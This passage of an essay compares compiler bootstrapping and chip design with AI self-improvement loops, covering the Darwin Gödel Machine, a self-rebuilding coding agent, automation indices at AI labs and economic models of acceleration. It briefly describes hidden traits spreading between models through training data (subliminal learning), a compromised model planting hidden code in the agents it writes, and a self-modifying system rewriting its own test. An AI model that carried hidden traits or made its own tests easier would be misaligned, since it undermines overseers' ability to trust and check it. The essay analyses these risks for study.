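| Case | Must behaviour stay the same? | Where do new ideas come from? | How do people check success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC compiling itself | Yes | Programmers | Compare two files |
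| Making a fixed AI model cheaper to run | Yes, or very nearly | Engineers or an AI system | Compare the answers, speed and cost |
| Monperrus's agent | Yes, where the description covers it | The description and a language model | Inspect the program by hand |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | A language model | Score the agent on programming tasks |

New ideas alone do not guarantee continued improvement. In the 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and could change those rules, including the ones it used for changing rules. For example, it started with "investigate extreme cases" and arrived at "investigate cases close to extremes". EURISKO designed circuits and became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a person before. But Lenat had to help it discard bad rules, and eventually its changes no longer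 led to enough new changes to keep it improving. Yudkowsky thinks this happened because its changes were either blind or produced by simple procedures, so it searched slowly and without the abstract knowledge that guides people.

### The same answers at a lower cost

A trained language model is a large set of fixed numbers, and producing an answer takes billions of multiplications. Engineers can rearrange these calculations to suit a particular chip, so that the model gives the same answers for less money, just as a recompiled compiler gives the same output in less time. Storing the numbers with fewer digits saves more money but may change some answers slightly.

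In a related case, AlphaEvolve sped up the matrix multiplication used to train Google's Gemini models. Gemini models proposed the changes, so the idea came from an AI system and not from a fixed list of rules. But the faster routine did the same calculation as before, so it sped up training without making the trained model more capable.

Cheaper answers can still produce better results if there is a reliable way to recognise a good one. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20 per cent of its attempts, each attempt is independent, and a test identifies correct solutions. If each attempt costs half as much, the same money buys two, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

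1 − 0.8² = 0.36

With four attempts the chance is 59 per cent, and with eight it is 83 per cent. The model has not changed, but the system around it solves more problems. An ordinary compiler gains nothing from repeated attempts because every attempt produces the same file. The model's benefit from extra attempts shrinks as the chance approaches 100 per cent, and there is none for problems the model can never solve.

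### A coding agent that rebuilt itself

Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, which here means only the program that connects a language model to its tools. The specification covered the commands the agent accepts, how it handles tools and errors, and its cycle of calling tools and reading the results.

He then gave the specification to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the instruction to "implement the spec in a single python file". The resulting program worked without any manual changes. When Monperrus gave this new agent the same specification and instruction, it wrote another working version. In his notation,

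agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

where s is the specification and F is the process of implementing it. This resembles the way a new compiler gets its first version from an older one and then compiles itself.

The two agents are not identical files, however. Monperrus checked both by hand against the specification. In a post on the experiment, Monperrus counts two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests, and concludes that the series reaches its fixed point immediately. This standard of equivalence is much weaker than GCC's. If the specification didn't cover speed, for instance, a fast agent and a very slow one would count as equivalent. The experiment also covered only two generations, so small differences could still build up over many.

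The agent also rebuilt only the small program that communicates with the language model, not the model itself, which did most of the difficult work. Monperrus reports that older or smaller models produced programs that did not run or did not behave correctly. He concludes that improving an agent means improving its specification, because anyone can regenerate the code. That holds for the program around the model, but a better model could improve the agent without changing the specification.

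The experiment therefore has the same main limit as self-compilation. Repeating it produces another agent that meets the same description, and producing a better agent requires a change from outside. The experiment is mainly valuable for showing that AI systems can now reproduce some of their own software from a page or two of ordinary language. A company called StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words for the same purpose, but checking such a large system is much harder.

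### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a practical AI system. Even a new tool for running tests might help one language model and hinder another. Zhang and colleagues' Darwin Gödel Machine instead makes a change and measures the result, without requiring a proof.

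The first agent had a language model and only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system selects an agent from an archive. The agent examines records of its own performance on programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The changed agent then attempts a set of tasks.

The archive keeps any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower, because its changes may become useful later. Agents with high scores and few descendants are more likely to be selected, but every agent has some chance.

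After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better editing tools, better handling of long texts and a step in which the agent reviewed proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements helped to produce further improvements. In one comparison, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents got better at programming but never worked on their successors. The full system did better, so the loop passes a small version of the windfall test. Self-compilation fails it, because building GCC with stage 3 instead of stage 2 doesn't change the result. A version that had no archive and always built on the most recent agent also did worse than the full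 system.

Among compilers, Lynn's series of three is the closest precedent for the Darwin Gödel Machine, but Lynn found the faults and wrote the improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model does both.

The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made every modification in both runs. The agents could improve how they used the model but not its underlying ability, because Zhang and colleagues left training new models to future work. People also chose the tasks and wrote the rules for selecting agents. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects more generally that in systems of this kind, people still define which changes are possible, how they are made and how success is measured. It concludes that no AI system has yet shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction.

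Later designs loosen some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by the results of all its descendants. This addresses the earlier system's weak assumption that the best programmer is also the best at improving itself. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, instead of between rounds. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in several fields. Someone must still protect the measure of success, because a system that could rewrite its own test might make the test easier.

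Scores are also a poor way to tell when gains level off, because they cannot exceed 100 per cent. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench quadrupled the odds of success, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the odds quadrupled again with every further 80 rounds, the score would rise to 80 and then 94 per cent. The curve would flatten even though the odds were growing exponentially. A real loss of momentum, as in EURISKO, could produce a similar curve.

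The scores are also uncertain. To save money, Zhang and colleagues first tested each new agent on only ten tasks, then tested the promising ones further. An agent that can solve half of all tasks would solve three or fewer out of ten about 17 per cent of the time by chance. Zhang and colleagues also think SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data. Neither chance nor training data affects a compiler writer's comparison of stages 2 and 3.

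### Hidden traits

Ken Thompson showed that a compiler can pass a hidden attack to its successors without leaving any trace in the source code. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a similar effect in language models in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on those numbers, and it preferred owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Undesirable behaviour could spread the same way.

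The parallel is fair in one important respect, because people can inspect all the source code or training data they are supposed to inspect and still miss a trait that passes to the next generation. The trait generally failed to pass when the two models came from different original models, much as Wheeler's check for hidden instructions works best with a compiler of different origin.

But Thompson's attack contains explicit instructions for copying itself exactly into every later compiler, whereas the preference for owls spread as a side effect of training. That preference might weaken or disappear over several generations, since nothing in the process restores it. Compilers that pass on an accidental fault are a closer match to it than Thompson's deliberate attack is.

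Monperrus draws another parallel, with a compromised language model that inserts hidden code into every agent it writes. In his experiment, however, each new agent uses a language model from outside the loop. If that model is compromised, it can insert the code each time, so the code does not need to copy itself. Switching to a clean model and regenerating the agent from the specification would remove the hidden code.

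Wheeler's check is much harder to apply to trained models. Two training runs that start from different random numbers produce different models even when nothing is wrong, so a mismatch would not show that either one has a hidden trait.

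## Is computer-aided chip design a good model of AI research by AI?

Chip design resembles AI research more closely than self-compilation does. Chip designers use computers to search for untried designs, they need experiments to find out whether those designs work, and each new generation of chips gives them more computing power for the next search. AI systems that do AI research would form the same kind of loop, and how well chip design models it depends on whether the AI loop would be stronger.

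### The two loops compared

| Feature | Computers designing chips | AI systems doing AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the research the tool can do | Programs draw most transistors; people choose the organisation, write the description and judge the tests | At Anthropic, AI leads about a quarter of the work and does none of it without people |
| Generation time | Two years or more | About three months to train a leading model |
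| Capital | A factory for each new process | Data centres, which serve several generations of models |
| Checking results | Exact for gates and layout rules, slow for a whole design; a missed fault means new masks | Quick where a test gives a score, slow and disputed for research ideas |
| Room for improvement | About a hundredfold with present technology, perhaps a millionfold in the end | Perhaps a trillionfold |

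The training time and the figures in the last row are rough estimates from Forethought. The millionfold limit for chips comes from the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit of information. The trillionfold limit for software is much more speculative. Forethought assumes that an AI system as capable as top human experts might first need 10²⁹ operations of training, and that a person learns with about 10²⁴. Software could then become 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Forethought adds another factor of about 10 million for learning more efficiently than people do, but there is no known example of such learning to measure.

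Chips were the more favourable technology in one respect, the return on research. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar, in line with what Bloom and colleagues found for transistors. For AI software, it estimates only about 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The chip figure counts equipment as well as labour, and would be lower for labour alone. However, better chips did not add to the supply of chip researchers. The case for faster progress in AI rests mainly on the chance that better AI systems will serve as additional AI researchers.

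### Bottlenecks, complexity and scarce computing

Once programs could draw transistors, verification took up most of the effort in chip design. Programming at Anthropic has changed in a similar way. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint. Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

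In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI progress to come in spurts for a similar reason. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI systems can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement cuts the total from 100 units to 55. A second cuts it to 50.5 and a third to 50.05, so progress stalls until someone improves the other process. Some processes are also close to their limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

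AI is likely to improve first at tasks with a clear score. Tom's Hardware reports that on an Anthropic test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. But Anthropic did not publish how much of its models' recent progress came from this kind of AI help and how much came from extra computing, data and human research.

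AI companies use their savings to build larger models, as chip companies used theirs to build more complex chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better software cuts the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. A company could train an equally capable model for a third of the price, but the computing used to train notable models instead grew four- to fivefold a year. The parallel with chips is only partial, because a larger AI model may be a better researcher, whereas a processor with more transistors did little to speed up the engineers designing its successor. The savings AI companies put into larger models can therefore still speed up later research.

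Both industries need expensive equipment for their experiments. Chip engineers wait for test wafers, and AI researchers compete for processors. According to an estimate in the same paper, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released, and the rest for experiments and other trial runs. The supply of computing power depends on local consent as well as money. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

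### Could AI do the whole job?

Design software took over drawing, wiring and much of the checking, though it never did a designer's whole job, and chip companies hired more engineers as it improved. But AI systems might take over an AI researcher's whole job. Several measurements from 2026 indicate how much of that job they can do now.

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in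 February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

Claude models also did the rating. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI systems carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

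Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two results are compatible, because the index measures who does the work, not how soon the next model arrives. Placement and routing would have scored high on a similar index for chip design by the early 1990s, when Intel still took four years to bring out a new processor. A smaller speed-up, such as 50 per cent, would also fit both results. But chip designers took about four decades to get from programs that listed wires to programs that chose and arranged gates, while Anthropic's figure rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. If it keeps rising at close to that rate, today's pace of progress is a poor guide to next year's.

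OpenAI made a comparable claim in the same month, saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* puts the ratio at 3.1 and cautions that it shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

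Other evidence is less favourable. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra on four attempts at autonomous research, which found weaknesses in both the AI systems' taste (their sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and how they carried out the work. AI companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. If AI systems lack taste, people would keep the role in AI research that they have in chip design, where they supply the judgement and software carries out much of the work.

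Anthropic has some evidence that its models' judgement is improving. It compared the next step Claude proposed in a research project with the one a human researcher had taken. Mythos Preview's proposal was better 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for models from 2025. However, Anthropic had deliberately picked 129 moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the test favoured the model.

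Staff surveys are weak evidence as well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic survey on automated research and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI systems did all of it. In that case, the feedback loop in AI research could become much stronger than the one in chip design while people still worked in it.

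### Eight rounds in two years

Even a weak loop can produce rapid growth if its rounds are short. A technology that improves by 9 per cent every three months doubles after eight rounds, or two years, which is the length of a chip generation and the pace of Moore's law. AI developers therefore need only small gains per round to match the rate that chip makers achieved with a new factory process.

Short rounds also make mistakes easier to correct. An AI team can usually change a program and start another run without the new masks and silicon that a chip team would need. Smaller adjustments to a finished model take days or weeks, so researchers can try many between full training runs.

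AI companies do not control all of this time, though. Training takes about three months partly because they keep choosing larger models. If software became ten times as efficient, a company could train the same model in about nine days, or spend 90 days on one with ten times as much effective training. Competition has pushed companies towards the larger model, just as it pushed chip makers towards more transistors. To shorten each round, AI companies would have to give up some of that extra capability.

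### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI's contribution to research is large enough for progress to accelerate without more people or more computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their test multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

The return to research is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.

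Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Across past models, tripling the computing used in training went with a rise of about 7 points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. To keep the loop going unaided, those 7 points would have to make research three times as productive, so that researchers could triple efficiency again. Each point would therefore have to raise research productivity by roughly 15 per cent.

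The actual figure appears to be lower. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. AI tools had no clear benefit for engineers at the start of that period, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

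Several of the inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate too high, and technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be about 4 per cent a point. But one recent estimate is that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall below 8 per cent, less than the 9 per cent implied by Anthropic's survey.

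An average over the whole period also hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the gain would be 19 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

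A note for METR (2026) by two of the same researchers describes the calibration as very loose and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing that AI companies would have to measure how much more research a team does when it switches from one model to the next. This is the windfall test that Yudkowsky proposed for Intel, and an AI company could run it.

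An acceleration could also remain narrow. AI systems might become very good at finding faster algorithms, and so at improving their own scores on such tasks, without getting much better at work that is harder to check. Something similar happened in chip design, where transistor counts grew exponentially for decades while their value to users grew much more slowly.

### Can more researchers make up for too little computing?

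AI research needs thinking to decide what to try and computing to try it. If AI systems supplied almost unlimited thinking while the number of processors stayed the same, the outcome would depend on how well thinking could replace computing.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). A σ above 1 means that labour can largely replace computing. A σ below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. If labour L and computing C matter equally at the start, research effort is

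R = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = √(L × C). The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases but computing does not.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 900 times | 2.0 | 30 | 240 |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could only double research effort. But when labour doubles, the three cases give almost the same result, so we cannot settle the dispute by looking at the modest help AI has given researchers so far.

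The last row corresponds to a scenario in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), in which 30 AI systems replace each human researcher and think 30 times as fast. The essay assumes σ is 1. Drawing also on surveys and interviews, it estimates that software progress would become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. It gives a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then fit into one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would.

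Some of the evidence that more researchers can make up for scarce computing power comes from interviews for a forecast called AI 2027, in which researchers guessed that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them down by about 40 per cent. They could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and waste fewer runs on bugs. If ten times as many researchers shared the same machines, each working at 60 per cent of the old speed, they would together make six times as much progress, minus whatever they lost by duplicating one another's work.

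People who expect a bottleneck doubt that small experiments can adequately replace large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that improvements in training methods have been worth about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A team without large machines could therefore miss a good idea or be unable to use it.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to wages, computing is probably a good substitute for employees. When Whitfill and Wu measured computing as raw computing power, σ was 2.58. But leading models grew so quickly that an experiment at their scale became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. When they instead counted how many such experiments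 a company could afford, σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is within the margin of error of zero, which would mean no substitution at all.

The two estimates lead to opposite forecasts, and both are uncertain. Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the inputs, and for research computing they applied a single 2024 ratio from OpenAI to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

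The history of chip design doesn't show how much extra labour achieves on its own, because chip companies increased their engineers, computers and test equipment together. No one has published results from a design team that got 900 times the labour and no extra machines.

### Three loops and one precedent

Besides the software and chip technology loops, Forethought describes a chip production loop, in which AI systems and robots build more factories and chips. The table shows Forethought's guesses at the odds that each loop alone would make progress accelerate if AI did all the work listed and neither regulation nor conflict interfered.

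| Loop | Work that AI would do | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | What chip history provides |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Software | All research at AI companies | Training models, about three months | 50% | An analogy |
| Chip technology | All research at chip and equipment makers | Adapting factories and making the new chips, many months | 65% | Direct evidence |
| Chip production | All labour in building and running factories | Building factories, years | 80% | Direct evidence on costs and delays |

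The history of chipmaking involves the same product, the same factories and many of the same physical experiments as the chip technology loop. It shows how much research each improvement took and how long a new process needed to reach customers. But people did that research, and nobody knows how well AI systems would do it. Forethought expects AI systems to take longer to learn chip research than AI research because much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice and the results require physical tests.

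History shows how long chip factories take to build and how much they cost. But the rising cost in Rock's law applies to factories that make ever finer transistors, and a loop that only copied existing factories would largely avoid it. Forethought's high odds are based on such copying, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and factories if raw materials did not run short.

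Chip history is least informative about the software loop, where AI companies are already using AI to do research. Its relevance there depends on whether thinking can substitute for computing power, which is disputed. If it can, AI companies could make rapid progress on the processors they already have, and the slow pace of chip factories would matter little. If it cannot, software research could grow only as fast as the supply of processors, which now grows about 3.3-fold a year, and delays in the chip industry would also delay AI research.

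The loops can also strengthen one another. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other research sectors. Growth became infinite within six years, and bottlenecks did not stop this if AI took over further tasks quickly enough. By Ord's theorem, a real loop could follow that curve to the end only if the time each round took shrank towards zero. But the simulation illustrates how a small amount of automation in slower sectors, including chips, might keep the software loop from stalling.
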